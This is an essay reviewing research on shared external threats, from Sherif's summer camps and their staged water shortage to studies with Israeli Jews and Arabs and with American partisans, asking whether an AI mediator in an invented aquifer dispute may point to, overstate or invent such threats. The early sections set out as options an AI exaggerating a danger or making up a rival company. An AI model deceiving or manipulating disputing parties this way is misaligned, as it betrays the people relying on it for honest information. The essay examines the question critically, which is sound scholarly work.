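# Should AI mediators invoke shared external threats to reduce human conflict?

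## What it means to invoke a shared threat, and why it might calm a dispute

People who are quarrelling sometimes stop, or at least pause, when something from outside endangers them all. An AI mediator is an AI system that helps two or more parties settle a dispute but cannot impose a settlement. To calm a dispute, it could point to a shared danger, exaggerate one or make one up. Whether it should do any of these things depends partly on whether they work and for how long, and partly on whether it is ethical for a neutral party to do them. No published experiment appears to have tested an AI mediator that invokes a shared threat, so any answer has to draw on related evidence from studies of groups in conflict, peace talks that followed a disaster, trials of AI mediators on other tasks, and research on how AI systems persuade.

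An invented dispute makes the options concrete. Two farming villages draw their water from the same aquifer, a layer of rock and gravel that holds water underground. Each village has one well. The water level is falling, each village blames the other's pumping, and talks about how to share the water have collapsed twice. The villages agree to let an AI mediator try. It has the hydrological surveys and the public register of water rights, and at some point in the talks it could say one of four things:

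1. Both wells will fail if pumping goes on as it is. The surveys support this.
2. A bottling company is seeking the water rights of both villages. Its application is in the register.
3. The wells will be dry by summer. The surveys say perhaps in ten years.
4. A company is coming for the water. No company is.

### What a mediator can do, and what counts as a threat

A mediator, unlike an arbitrator, cannot decide the dispute. According to *What is Arbitration?* by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency that also administers disputes, the parties to an arbitration agree to submit their case to one or more arbitrators, who make a binding decision. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a 2018 treaty, describes the mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties", as quoted in a United Nations (2025) lecture on the treaty. An arbitrator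 could fix each village's share of the water, but the AI mediator can only ask, explain, propose and warn. Most of its influence therefore comes from what it chooses to tell the villagers.

A shared external threat is a danger from outside the dispute that would harm both sides. A threat made up of people, such as a rival group, a state or a bottling company, is a common enemy. A flood, a drought or a failing aquifer is a shared hazard.

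The aquifer fits the definition imperfectly, because the villages' own pumps are draining it. The threat is still external to their dispute, since they are arguing over shares and both would lose the water whoever won. But unlike a warning about a flood, a warning about the aquifer implies some blame, and each village may well think the other is the one being blamed.

An overstated threat is a real danger that the mediator describes as more likely, nearer or worse than the evidence supports. "Dry by summer" puts the failure of the wells most of a decade too early. A manufactured threat is a danger that the mediator invents or stages, for instance by showing the villagers a forged letter from a company. A mediator can overstate or manufacture both hazards and enemies, for example by describing a company's idle enquiry as a takeover or by inventing a poison in the groundwater. The three theories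 behind most of the evidence concern which of the four statements would calm the villages. Which of them a mediator may properly make is a separate question.

### Clashing goals and shared ones

Realistic conflict theory explains hostility between groups by what the groups want and whether both can have it. As McKenzie and Twose summarize it in *Applications and Extensions of Realistic Conflict Theory*, contradictory goals lead to conflict, and goals that require cooperation reduce it. The theory owes most to the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who ran a series of experiments at boys' summer camps between 1949 and 1954.

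Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* argues that attitudes between groups depend on the working relation between them. Members come to think well of the other group when the two groups' aims fit together, and to despise it when one can gain only at the other's expense. Sherif rejected the explanation that hostility is mainly the work of frustrated or prejudiced individuals, observing that in a strike or a war the most responsible members of each group organise the fight and the ordinary good member goes along. Nor can a group's conduct towards outsiders be inferred from its conduct at home. Sherif cited a count in which Britain fought twenty wars between 1850 and 1941 and Germany eight, and attributed the British figure to keeping an empire rather than to anything in British domestic life. On this view, the villagers' competition for water causes their dislike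 of each other, rather than the reverse, because a litre that one village pumps is a litre that the other cannot.

Sherif's remedy is to change the relation between hostile groups through a superordinate goal, which is a goal that both groups want and neither can reach alone. Sherif expected the groups to cooperate towards such a goal, but thought it would take a series of joint tasks, not just one, to reduce the hostility. Preserving the aquifer looks like a superordinate goal, because the aquifer will still run dry if only one village halves its pumping.

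Sherif thought several common mediation methods were weak without a superordinate goal. People ignore favourable information about a group they dislike, or reinterpret it to fit what they already believe. Friendly gatherings give them new chances to trade insults. Leaders who make peace before their followers are ready lose their support. Sherif thought a superordinate goal makes all of these methods more effective, and that leaders in particular can take bolder steps because their members will back them. On this reasoning, it would not be enough for an AI mediator to convince the two village heads of a common danger, because the villagers would have to feel it too.

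In the aquifer case, a mediator who warns that both wells will fail is also telling the villages that they have less water to divide than they had supposed. Every litre one village takes from the aquifer's safe yield is still unavailable to the other. The warning therefore gives them a shared goal of saving the aquifer but also sharpens their dispute over who should cut back. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on whether the mediator can pair the warning with joint work, such as common metering or a pipeline that both villages pay for.

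### Conflict outside, peace inside

In *Folkways* (1906), the sociologist William Graham Sumner divided the social world of early peoples into the "we-group" and everyone else, and wrote that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside". Internal quarrels would weaken the group in war, so the group develops law, government and discipline to stop them. The same situation produces both loyalty to insiders and contempt for outsiders, which suggests that it would be hard to create the loyalty without some of the contempt.

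Sumner was describing groups that already existed, and the two villages are not one group. In *The Sociology of Conflict*, published in English in 1904, the German sociologist Georg Simmel discussed a case that fits them better, in which parties with nothing in common, or even at odds, combine against a shared enemy. In one of his examples, the most radical Whigs in the English Parliament, led by William Pulteney, joined the Tories, their opponents on principle, to bring down the Whig minister Robert Walpole. Simmel held that struggle shows its unifying power most strongly when it joins rivals in this way. Such alliances are usually defensive. The more the allies differ, the fewer interests they share, until only self-preservation is left. The two villages could still agree to keep a bottling company out, even if they agreed on nothing else.

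Where nothing else holds allies together, their unity tends to end once the threat is gone. The Greek cities united against Persia and split once the danger had passed. The Swiss united against Austria and stayed together, which Simmel explained by saying that the struggle had only brought out a unity that was already latent. He thought a standing threat was better than an actual fight at binding mutually hostile parties over a long period, and cited the Achaean League in ancient Greece, whose surrounding enemies were all busy elsewhere for the time being. His conclusion that a group may show "political sagacity" if it takes care "to provide for enemies", so that its members stay aware of their unity, is uncomfortable when applied to AI mediators.

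Danger can also break a group up. In peacetime, people who do not get on can keep apart, but an attack forces them together. Simmel observed that a divided family in this situation either secures its unity for a long time or destroys it for good. *The Functions of Social Conflict*, by the American sociologist Lewis Coser (1956), develops this argument, saying that groups in continual struggle tolerate little dissent and tend to split or force dissenters out when it surfaces. Coser considered this a loss, because a group can learn from internal conflict that something is wrong and adjust. If a farmer asks about pumping limits at the anti-company meeting, neighbors united against the bottlers may start to see that farmer as a traitor.

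Coser also distinguished realistic conflict, in which people want a specific result from whoever stands in their way, from nonrealistic conflict, in which they need to release tension and any suitable target will do. If the company really is after the water, fighting it is realistic. But the company could also serve as a substitute target, and then the villagers would feel better about each other without settling the question of shares.

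The behavioural researchers Weisel and Zultan (2021) argue in *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation* that people help their group when they see it as under threat, but help themselves when they see themselves as under threat. The wording of a warning might therefore matter a good deal. Villagers may pull together if they are told that the valley is losing its water, but fill every tank they have if they are told that their own taps will be dry by summer.

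### Redrawing the line around "us"

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio, two American social psychologists, start from group favouritism rather than from goals or enemies. Their common ingroup identity model rests on the observation that people sort one another into "us" and "them" on the slightest grounds and then treat "us" better. The model widens who counts as "us" without trying to remove that favouritism. People who acquire a common ingroup identity, the sense that two groups belong to one larger group, should extend to former outsiders some of the goodwill they already have for their own group.

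In *Reducing Prejudice*, Dovidio and Gaertner explain this as a chain in which some feature of the contact between two groups, such as cooperation, changes how members picture the groups, which then changes what they feel, believe and do. The villagers might picture themselves in four ways: as two separate villages, as one valley, as two villages within one valley (a "dual identity"), or as individuals. Seeing two separate villages maintains the bias. Seeing individuals reduces it by removing the favoritism people show their own side, while seeing one valley reduces it by extending some of that favoritism to former outsiders.

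A threat comes in at the start of the chain, where a common identity is formed. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, describe two ways to build one: remind people of a membership they already share, such as a school, a company or a nation, or introduce something else they have in common, such as a goal or a fate. A shared threat, such as a failing aquifer or a predatory company, is a common fate. But the mediator could also build a common identity without mentioning danger, by talking about the valley's market, its dialect or the families with relatives in both villages. The larger group does not even need outsiders. *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* deals with the extreme case, in which the group is humanity and includes every human being.

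The model has known weaknesses. A common identity is hard to maintain when daily life keeps reinforcing the old groups, and people who value their group's distinctness may respond to talk of sameness by insisting on the difference. Dovidio and colleagues also note that majorities tend to prefer a single group identity, while minorities prefer a dual identity. If one village is ten times the size of the other, the smaller one may hear "we are all one valley" as a plan to absorb it.

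### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly on whether a shared threat has to be an enemy. Consider the true warning about the aquifer, with no company involved. Realistic conflict theory gives a reason to expect some calming, provided that saving the water takes both villages. So does the common ingroup identity model, provided that the villagers start to think of themselves as one valley. The thesis of Sumner, Simmel and Coser gives much less reason, because it is about struggle with opponents, and here there is no opponent. Weisel and Zultan also note that some evolutionary arguments for cooperation in conflict do not apply to natural disasters. The distinction between enemies and other threats is not perfectly sharp, though. Simmel thought that the fire brigade, which fights no enemy, was perhaps the only organisation as centralised as an army, because it faces demands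 of the same form.

Now suppose that the bottling company is real but that either village could block it alone by lodging an objection. Neither village needs the other, so they have no superordinate goal, and realistic conflict theory gives no particular reason to expect the dispute to ease. The cohesion thesis still predicts that the villages will draw together, but it implies that their alliance will loosen if the company withdraws, unless something else has come to sustain it. The identity model implies that a shared identity could outlast the threat if the villagers had come to think of themselves as people of the valley, but that they would have little left to share if they had only seen themselves as the company's opponents. Sherif accepted that a common enemy pulls groups together but objected to the method, arguing that uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts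 in the long run.

The theories also differ in how much they depend on the threat being real. Cohesion and common identity both work through what people perceive, so an invented company should work as well as a real one for as long as the villagers believe in it. Sherif's wording is stricter, since he describes goals with "real and compelling value for all groups concerned". Villagers could still jointly petition against a company that does not exist, and they might like each other better for it, at least until they found out.

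## Muzafer Sherif's summer camps, 1949 to 1954

Sherif's objection to common enemies and his confidence in superordinate goals came out of three summer camps for boys of eleven and twelve. He ran them with Carolyn Wood Sherif, his wife and fellow psychologist, and a team of younger researchers who posed as camp staff. They planned to form two groups from boys who did not know one another, set the groups at odds, and then look for a way to reconcile them, all in about three weeks. They completed the plan only at the last camp. Bazar points out in *Journey to Robbers Cave*, a history based on the Sherifs' papers, that Sherif tended to merge the three camps in later summaries. But the staff tried a common enemy at the first camp, were found out at the second, and used superordinate goals only at the third.

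### 1949: a softball team as the enemy

Sherif and Sherif describe the first camp, in Connecticut, in *Ingroup and Intergroup Relations*. Twenty-four boys spent three days together making friends. The staff then split them into two units, placing each boy in the one with fewer of his new friends, so that only 35% of the boys' friendship choices were within their own unit. The units became the Red Devils and the Bull Dogs, and a tournament with prizes for the winners made them hostile to each other. Boys turned on the "best friends" they had picked when they arrived, raided each other's cabins and hoarded green apples to throw. One high-ranking boy went to the other group on his own initiative to make peace. That group pelted him with apples, and his own group scolded him for trying when he returned.

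The staff then arranged a match between an outside team and a team drawn from the whole camp, and the Sherifs report that conflict between the two groups fell. Sherif (1958) called the results effective but gave no measurements. The match was also a weak test. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) reprints the plan for the 1954 camp, which describes the common enemy as an expedient for reducing the hostility left over from the experiment.

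Bazar gives a less favorable account, in which the softball match made peace only for a while, gave the boys a new conflict with a third group, and left the original one unresolved. *Them and Us* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018), a review of a later book about the camps, reports that many of the boys went home bruised and bearing grudges. The accounts are compatible if the effect was real but short, as Simmel's examples would also lead one to expect. The opposing softball team threatened the boys with nothing worse than losing a game, so the 1949 camp is better evidence about shared rivals than about shared danger.

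Sherif stopped using a common enemy to reduce conflict after 1949 because he expected it to lead to larger conflicts in the long run. The camp did not show this happening. The Sherifs themselves described it as what would have followed if they had kept the common enemy going.

The objection also applies only to enemies. A drought is not a group and cannot retaliate, so the objection does not apply to a mediator that warns two villages about a falling aquifer. It is a serious objection to a mediator that rallies them against a bottling company, even a real one, because this may replace a small quarrel in the valley with a larger one.

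### 1953: the boys who would not fight

The second camp, in upstate New York, never reached the reconciliation stage. *Status in experimentally produced groups*, by Sherif, White and Harvey, reports from the part the team completed that a boy's rank in his group influenced how the others judged his performance. The account of what went wrong comes from the psychologist and writer Gina Perry, who worked through the archive and interviewed former staff and campers.

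The boys had again made friends before the staff divided them, and this time the friendships lasted. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) reports that when one winning team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, a counsellor called the boys "soft". As time ran short, some of the staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. A colleague who disapproved told Perry that the experiment should have been like watching a rat in a maze, and "you don't push the rat". According to the Dublin Review of Books, the boys made up after every such provocation.

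The fallen tent was also a manufactured threat. Unlike a mediator, the staff wanted to start a fight, so they faked an attack by the other group, whereas the water failure they faked a year later was meant to end one.

Meanwhile the boys were working out what was going on. One asked what the microphones in the rafters of the mess hall were for. Both teams accused the staff of favouritism, and the staff were in fact adjusting scores to keep the contest close. A rumour spread that the camp was an experiment in which the boys were supposed to fight, and then one of them found a staff notebook of observations about the groups. Sherif stopped the study. At first he acknowledged in print that the boys had worked out what was happening. Bazar notes that later accounts instead gave "unfavorable conditions" and "errors in judgment" as the reasons.

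Platow and Hunter (2014), in *Necessarily collectivistic*, defend the camps and treat the 1953 camp as an informative contrast. They think the boys saw the competition as friendly because they already had friends on the other side and felt they were all one camp. They cite a 1983 replication by Tyerman and Spencer that found the same. This reading is plausible, and hopeful for two villages with relatives in common. But the 1949 boys had also made friends before the split and still fought, so earlier friendship cannot be the whole explanation. It is hard to say how much of the peace in 1953 came from the boys' friendships and how much from their suspicion that the staff wanted them to fight.

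### 1954: meals, films and firecrackers

For the third attempt, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, the staff skipped the opening days in which all the boys made friends. The twenty-two boys came from settled, middle-class Protestant families in one city and had not known each other before. They arrived in two groups, and at first neither knew the other existed. In the first stage, which lasted five or six days, the groups hiked, cooked and swam separately and became the Rattlers and the Eagles. The second stage was a tournament, which led to flag burnings and cabin raids and left both groups wanting nothing more to do with each other. The third stage was meant to reconcile them. By then some homesick Eagles had gone home, leaving nine Eagles and eleven Rattlers.

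The third stage began with contact alone, because many people at the time believed that bringing hostile groups together in pleasant surroundings would be enough to reconcile them. Sherif and colleagues describe seven such meetings in two days, including meals, a film show and a Fourth of July fireworks outing. None of them helped. When the Rattlers noticed that their pencils were "Eagle" brand, they dropped them. Whichever group reached the dining hall second called out "Ladies first", and lunch on the second day ended with the groups throwing rolls and mashed potato for eight or ten minutes, with a promise to continue at supper.

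That trial lasted only two days and came straight after the tournament, when the boys were angriest. The trial of shared goals that followed lasted most of five days, so time may explain some of the difference between them.

### The water tank

The staff introduced the first superordinate goal that same afternoon by cutting off the camp's drinking water, which ran down from a tank on the mountain more than a mile away. They shut the valve at the tank, rolled two large boulders over it and stuffed sacking into the tap at the camp end. They also moved the tank's ladder about thirty feet away. They told each group that there seemed to be trouble with the water system and that the boys should fill their canteens. They added that vandals had tampered with the system in the past. Sherif and colleagues write that they mentioned vandals to keep the boys from blaming the staff for their thirst. After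 the warning, the staff drained the remaining water from the pipes through taps that the boys could not see. They kept an emergency supply in the kitchen without telling the boys.

The staff waited until four o'clock, when the canteens would be nearly empty, and then gathered both groups at a row of dry taps. They said the fault might be in the pipe, at the pump or at the tank, and that finding it would take about 25 people. Boys from both groups volunteered. They searched in four parties, without mixing the groups, and met at the tank about an hour later having found nothing. Some Rattlers found the ladder, and boys from both groups climbed up and saw that the tank was three-quarters full. Mills, the Rattlers' leader, then found the sacking that was blocking the tank's tap. For the next half hour, between 15 and 19 boys crowded round the tap, taking turns with pocket knives and shouting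 advice, until a staff member cleared it with wrenches. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had come without canteens, and nobody jeered "Ladies first". By then, boys who had drifted away from the work were catching lizards and carving whistles together.

The peace between the two groups lasted until supper, when they threw food at each other again. They were good-natured at first, then less so, and someone had to stop them. The next day, when Mills heard about a possible camping trip, he asked whether "those damn Eagles" were going.

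So the best-known success of shared goals began with two manufactured threats. The first was a shared hazard, the water shortage. The boys were really thirsty, but the staff had staged both the shortage and the search for its cause. The second was the hint of a common enemy, although the team had ruled out common enemies on principle. The staff let the boys suppose that vandals had cut off the water this time, without saying so.

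This episode cannot settle whether thirst alone would have been enough to unite the boys, because the story about vandals may also have contributed. The published account records no talk of vandals at the tank, and the stated purpose of the vandal story was to protect the staff, not to unite the boys. But the boys found a stuffed tap and boulders on a valve, neither of which looks like an accident, and vandals were the only suspects anyone had offered them.

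Readers of Sherif's shorter accounts would not know to ask this question. The 1958 article lists a water shortage among the shared goals without saying that the staff had arranged it, and describes the problems put to the boys as "real". The textbook chapter by Sherif and Sherif refers to an "apparent breakdown" and leaves out the vandals.

### From the film to the bus home

The next goal involved no danger. Both groups wanted to see *Treasure Island*, and the staff said that renting it would cost $15, more than the camp could pay. This problem was also staged, as the film was already in camp. After some haggling, in which one boy proposed that his own group pay nothing, the groups agreed to pay $3.50 each. This worked out to 31 cents each for the Rattlers and 39 for the Eagles, which the boys accepted as fair between groups although it was not fair between individuals. They still sat mostly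 with their own group to watch the film, but they had negotiated a cost-sharing agreement the day after the mashed potato fight. For the villages, the nearest equivalent might be an agreement to split the bill for water meters.

Two days later the staff took both groups to a lake sixty miles away. At lunchtime the driver pretended that the truck needed to fetch the food would not start, a performance Sherif and colleagues call completely convincing. The staff had parked it facing uphill, so that pushing looked hopeless, and had left the tug-of-war rope nearby. The boys tied the rope to the bumper and pulled, at first with the Eagles on one end and the Rattlers on the other. When the truck "broke down" again before supper, they lined up regardless of group. The staff had also mixed up the tent parts, so that neither group could pitch camp without trading with the other.

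The only unstaged shared threat in the account was a water moccasin, a venomous snake, at the lake. The Rattlers saw it, got out of the water, and warned the Eagles when they arrived. All the boys stood on the pier talking about it for a quarter of an hour, then swam together at another spot. This happened after the first truck episode and a lunch the two groups had made together, so it may show only that boys who are already getting along will warn each other of danger.

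At the last campfire, the groups took turns performing skits for each other on their own initiative. The boys asked to go home on one bus, and on the way the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone.

The staff measured the boys' attitudes after the tournament and again at the end. They asked each boy who his friends were and whom he most disliked, and had him rate the other group on six traits, such as "brave" or "sneaky".

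| Measure | After the tournament | After the shared goals |
|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles | 6.4% | 36.4% |
| Eagles' friendship choices that went to Rattlers | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Rattlers' "most disliked" choices that went to Eagles | 75% | 15% |
| Eagles' "most disliked" choices that went to Rattlers | 95% | 47.1% |
| Rattlers' ratings of Eagles that were unfavourable | 53% | 4.5% |
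| Eagles' ratings of Rattlers that were unfavourable | 76.9% | 22.6% |

The Eagles gave 15 of their 56 friendship choices to Rattlers, which is 26.8%, so the printed 23.2% looks like an error, but correcting it doesn't change the pattern. The changes are large and all in the same direction, although most friendships stayed within the groups and the Eagles warmed to the other group less than the Rattlers did. Mason, who had led the Eagles through the tournament, kept saying that they should do things by themselves, but fewer of them listened to him.

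The numbers are also very small. Eleven boys rated six traits each, for a total of 66 ratings, so a single rating moves the Rattlers' percentage by a point and a half. The experiment had only one pair of groups, at one camp, and no comparison pair that went through the same week without the shared goals.

### How far the staff steered the result

Perry argues that the staff were never the neutral observers they claimed to be. They supplied the matches for the flag burning, sat in while the boys planned raids, and let the food fights run until the cooks threatened to quit. O. J. Harvey, the graduate student who organised the 1954 camp, picked athletic boys because he expected them to compete harder. He also told Perry that the staff were afraid the Eagles would fall apart and go home if they lost the tournament, "so we deliberately let them win". Following the psychologist Michael Billig,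 Perry adds that the staff were a third group at each camp, and the most powerful one. Herbert Kelman, who worked on the 1953 camp and left afterwards, thought Robbers Cave was more choreography than experiment, according to the Dublin Review of Books.

Perry acknowledges the limits of this evidence in *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (2018). She says that the men's memories were often hazy, that she could talk only to those she found who were willing, and that her book on the camps reconstructs some dialogue and feelings. The interviews with staff also took place more than half a century after the camps. Still, much of the charge does not depend on memory. Sherif and Sherif themselves say that they included camp skills in the tournament so that they could manipulate the scores.

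Platow and Hunter acknowledge that the camp studies have faults but still defend them. Few experiments since have created groups that had their own histories and customs and mattered so much to their members. Platow and Hunter would rather learn about group conflict from three weeks with such groups than from strangers in a laboratory. In their own defense, Sherif and colleagues acknowledge that they had "elaborately prepared" the settings for the shared goals, but say that the boys then did the discussing, planning and deciding.

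I think Perry's criticism weakens the evidence about the conflict more than the evidence about the reconciliation. If adults hand out the matches, a burned flag is weak evidence of what competition does to boys when left alone. The staff could stall a truck, but they could not so easily make a Rattler take hold of the Eagles' end of the rope or spend his group's prize money on the Eagles. Some doubt remains about the reconciliation too, because the counsellors who collected the friendship choices at the end had lived with the groups, knew the hypothesis and needed the camp to succeed after the previous year's failure. I would trust the direction of the change but not rely on its size.

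### Shared goals and staged ones

Robbers Cave is reasonable evidence that hostile groups can come to like each other through a series of tasks that require both groups, and that one task is not enough. The film task suggests that the task need not involve a threat. The camp is much weaker evidence on whether the threat may be false, because the staff staged every planned goal. Without a real water failure to compare with the fake one, we can't tell whether the staging added anything beyond convenience.

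Sherif did later point to the obvious urgency that a staged problem can have. Sherif's *Creative Alternatives To A Deadly Showdown*, which proposes human survival as a superordinate goal for the nuclear powers, describes the camp problems as "a naked necessity for all to see and feel". Nobody needed an expert to interpret them. Nuclear war was a real and far greater danger, but experts argued over how many people it would kill, and that argument obscured its urgency. Sherif proposed presenting the true danger more vividly. An AI mediator with survey evidence that the wells may fail in ten years has the same difficulty, and it would be tempting to exaggerate by saying they will be dry by summer.

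The deception at Robbers Cave also needed conditions that few mediators will have. The site was isolated, and the staff charged a small fee partly because it let them ask parents not to visit. Sherif and colleagues had decided beforehand that the boys must not be able to discover the manipulation, even by comparing notes with the other group. This precaution was sensible because groups compare notes once they begin to cooperate. Two villages that join forces against an invented company will soon ask each other who has seen its letter, and either can check the company register.

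Only the 1953 camp shows what happens when participants discover the manipulation while it is still under way. The staff lost their authority, and Sherif had to abandon the study. This is weak evidence about trust, because the boys had resented the staff before the notebook turned up and nobody measured how they felt afterwards.

The other campers' parents had signed consent forms for a research camp, but the researchers had promised a "wholesome cooperative living experience" and, as Bazar found, said nothing about setting the boys against one another. The boys themselves had agreed to nothing, and no one told them about the experiment until Perry contacted them some sixty years later. Doug, who went from the 1953 camp to hospital after an injury in a baseball game, conceded that the experience might have made him tougher but said that "morally it was the wrong thing to do."

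## Common enemies in experiments with Israeli Jews and Arabs and with American partisans

The Rattlers and the Eagles had been rivals for only days when Sherif's staff began trying to reconcile them. Two later research projects tested shared threats on people whose divisions are much older, and got conflicting results. A German and Israeli team found that people following a conversation about a shared threat paid less attention to whether each speaker was Jewish or Arab, or black or white. Researchers working with American partisans found that an article about the country's foreign enemies made Republicans less willing to learn from Democrats. The two teams measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

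### A memory test for "us" and "them"

Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019), in *Unite against*, asked if a common threat changes whether people notice the division between two groups at all, which is more basic than whether they like the other group. They used a memory test instead of asking participants directly, because most people have heard that a common enemy unites and could give the expected answer.

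Each participant watches what looks like a conversation among eight people, four from each of two groups. Forty-eight statements appear one after another, each beside the face or name of a randomly chosen speaker. The instructions never mention the groups. In a surprise test, the participant then sees the same 48 statements mixed with 48 new ones and has to say who made each statement or mark it as new.

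Someone who has forgotten that Ahmed made a remark may still remember that an Arab speaker made it, and so guess Hassan rather than Noam. People who mix up speakers within a group more often than across groups have been sorting them by group. A statistical model separates memory for a speaker's group from memory for individual speakers, memory for the statements, and guessing. The model's estimate of group memory ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher number means stronger sorting.

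The team described four studies in detail. Flade (2020), in *Unpacking the boxes we put people in*, a doctoral thesis that includes them, gives these figures:

| Participants | Speakers | Threat they discussed | Comparison topic | Group memory, threat | Group memory, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 183 Americans | Black and white Americans | Islamist terrorism | Housing, hobbies, work | 0.14 | 0.35 |
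| 144 Americans | Black and white Americans | Islamist terrorism | Racism | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 101 people in Germany | Men and women | Islamist terrorism | Assorted neutral topics | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 168 Israelis | Jews and Arabs | Cancer | Everyday habits | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The first result may have another explanation. Bomb recipes are a more gripping topic than commuting, and the participants who read about them also remembered the individual speakers less well, so they may have stopped looking at the faces. For the second study, the team wrote the statements in matched pairs, so that "Drones can't protect us from Islamism" in one version became "Guns can't protect us from racism" in the other. The gap grew, and memory for individual speakers no longer differed clearly. But a conversation about racism probably draws attention to race, so the common enemy probably doesn't explain the whole gap.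 The third study returned to neutral topics, kept the matched sentences, and found a gap again.

### Cancer in place of an enemy

The Israeli study comes closest to a mediator's problem. Its 86 Jewish and 82 Arab participants, all citizens of Israel and most of them students, took the test in Hebrew or Arabic. The researchers wanted to use a common enemy but could not find one because, as Flade explains, no third party threatens Israelis and Palestinians equally when seen through the conflict. They also could not appeal to a shared regional identity, since the conflict is about each side's right to live there. Humanity was the only larger group left, and they chose cancer as the threat.

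So the best-known result about common enemies in a violent conflict concerns a shared hazard. That is encouraging for a mediator who would rather not cast any person or group as the enemy. It also suggests that in the most bitter disputes, where a mediator might most want a common enemy, there may be none that the mediator can honestly name.

The team wrote four conversations for this study. One was about the conflict, with lines such as "Jerusalem belongs to my group," and the others were about everyday habits, student life and cancer. Group memory was about 0.56 for the conflict, 0.32 for everyday habits, 0.26 for student life and 0.09 for cancer. On the simpler measure, which only compares the two kinds of mistake, Jewish and Arab participants both showed this decline, although each conversation had only 19 to 24 participants from each community.

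Talk about student life was meant to represent a common goal, but it did no better than talk about sofas and social media. This is a weak test of Sherif's superordinate goals, because the speakers only said things like "I need a quiet atmosphere to study" and nobody had to do anything together. Flade acknowledges that statements in random order can hardly convey that two groups need each other.

In a popular summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Flade writes that the effect occurred even for Jewish and Arab participants "who were discussing the Israeli-Palestinian conflict." According to the thesis, however, different participants read the conversations about the conflict and the common threat, and those who read about the conflict sorted the speakers into Jews and Arabs the most. The study shows that Jews and Arabs notice the divide less when the conversation is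 about cancer, but it doesn't show that mentioning cancer would help once they discuss the conflict, as they eventually must in mediation.

### From less sorting to less conflict

The four studies belong to a series of eleven, and some of the others found no effect. The pooled effect across all eleven is 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.60), which is small to medium by the usual conventions. Results varied widely between studies.

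Two of the weaker studies used priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before measuring its effect. Participants read an essay about attacks by Islamic State or watched a video about climate change, then followed a conversation about something else. Flade suspects, with hindsight, that this was too weak to change how people sorted the speakers. If so, a mediator who mentions the falling aquifer once and then returns to pumping quotas will probably have little effect. In the studies that worked, speakers from both groups talked about the danger throughout the conversation. The nearest equivalent would be a session in which villagers from both sides discuss what happens when the wells fail.

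Less sorting may not mean more goodwill. In a follow-up with 171 Germans, Flade again found that a common threat weakened sorting, by 0.31 on the same scale. The study tested several explanations and found no support for any of them, including that the threat brings out what the two groups share, that an enemy's enemy starts to look like a friend, and that ordinary differences seem small beside someone as different as a terrorist. Participants did not expect black and white speakers to like each other more when the speakers discussed terrorism, although they did rate the two groups as overlapping more. The study took many measures in one session, so it may have missed something. The DFG, a German research funder, has supported a project on these thought processes since 2021, but Flade's publication list at the University of Mainz, updated in April 2026, has no later paper on the effect.

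Flade also argues that not noticing groups can make it harder to reconcile them. A good experience with one Arab colleague improves someone's opinion of Arabs only if they keep in mind that the colleague is Arab. Villagers who forget for an evening who comes from which village may get on well but still distrust the other village the next day.

### Three news articles and a bot

Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022), in *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, measured behaviour with money at stake. Between October 2019 and January 2020 they recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats, each of whom read one of three Reuters articles. The articles covered early human drawings found in South Africa, Fourth of July celebrations in several American cities, and Russia, Iran and China conspiring against American military and political interests. Earlier research had found that both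 parties trust Reuters equally, and the team chose the three articles from 43 candidates after testing what each one brought to mind.

The participants then estimated what percentage of immigrants who arrived between 2011 and 2015 had been to college, and earned more for a more accurate answer. After a first guess, each participant saw a guess supposedly from someone in the other party and could revise their own. It actually came from a bot that always gave a number about 50 points away from the participant's. The team measured willingness to learn from the other side by how far participants moved towards the bot's guess.

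Republicans who had read about the foreign enemies moved significantly less towards the supposed Democrat than Republicans who had read about the drawings. Among Democrats, the choice of article made no significant difference. The Fourth of July article did not backfire in either party, so a reminder of being American was not enough to make Republicans move less.

Participants were asked at the end how strongly they identified with being American and with each party. Republicans who had read about the enemies felt more American than those in the comparison group, but no closer to Democrats. Democrats who had read the same article felt less American. The Republicans' stronger American identity therefore didn't bring the goodwill toward Democrats that the common ingroup identity model predicts.

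On 3 January 2020, during the experiment, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani in Iraq, and many people feared a war. Jahani and colleagues compared people who took part before and after that date. Republicans who took part afterwards learned even less from the supposed Democrat, whichever article they had read, and felt more American. Democrats' sense of being American did not change.

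### How much the backfire can bear

The evidence is less firm than you would expect from the headline figure of 1,670 participants, because the central comparison involves 314 Republicans. A significant result among Republicans and a non-significant one among Democrats also does not establish that the parties differ, since the effect might exist among Democrats but be too weak for an experiment of this size to detect.

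Two of the supporting findings are weaker evidence about common enemies than they seem. Strong Republicans learned less from the bot than moderate ones did, but the team pooled all three articles for that comparison. It therefore shows that committed partisans discount the other side, which is unsurprising, and not that the enemy article affected them more. The comparison around Suleimani's death also pools the articles. Much else was happening in January 2020, including the start of President Trump's impeachment trial in the Senate, which would have been enough to make Republicans unwilling to listen to Democrats.

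The intervention was one article and the researchers measured its effect within minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a threat they live with for months. The researchers also didn't measure hostility. Someone who guesses 30% and then hears 80% from a stranger has good reason not to revise the guess much, and a participant may think Democrats unreliable on immigration without disliking them any more than before.

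For mediation, though, it may be more useful to know whether each side is willing to learn from the other. The two villages can share an aquifer without being fond of each other, but they need to believe each other's pumping figures, or at least adjust their own estimates when the other side produces better ones. Naming a common enemy would make mediation harder if it made one side stop considering the other's figures.

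### The rival as the enemy's friend

Jahani and colleagues propose that a common enemy backfires when each side suspects the other of siding with the enemy. When rivals already dislike and distrust each other as much as they do any foreigner, news of a foreign threat makes people question who is loyal. They become more patriotic but less inclined to consider members of the other party patriots.

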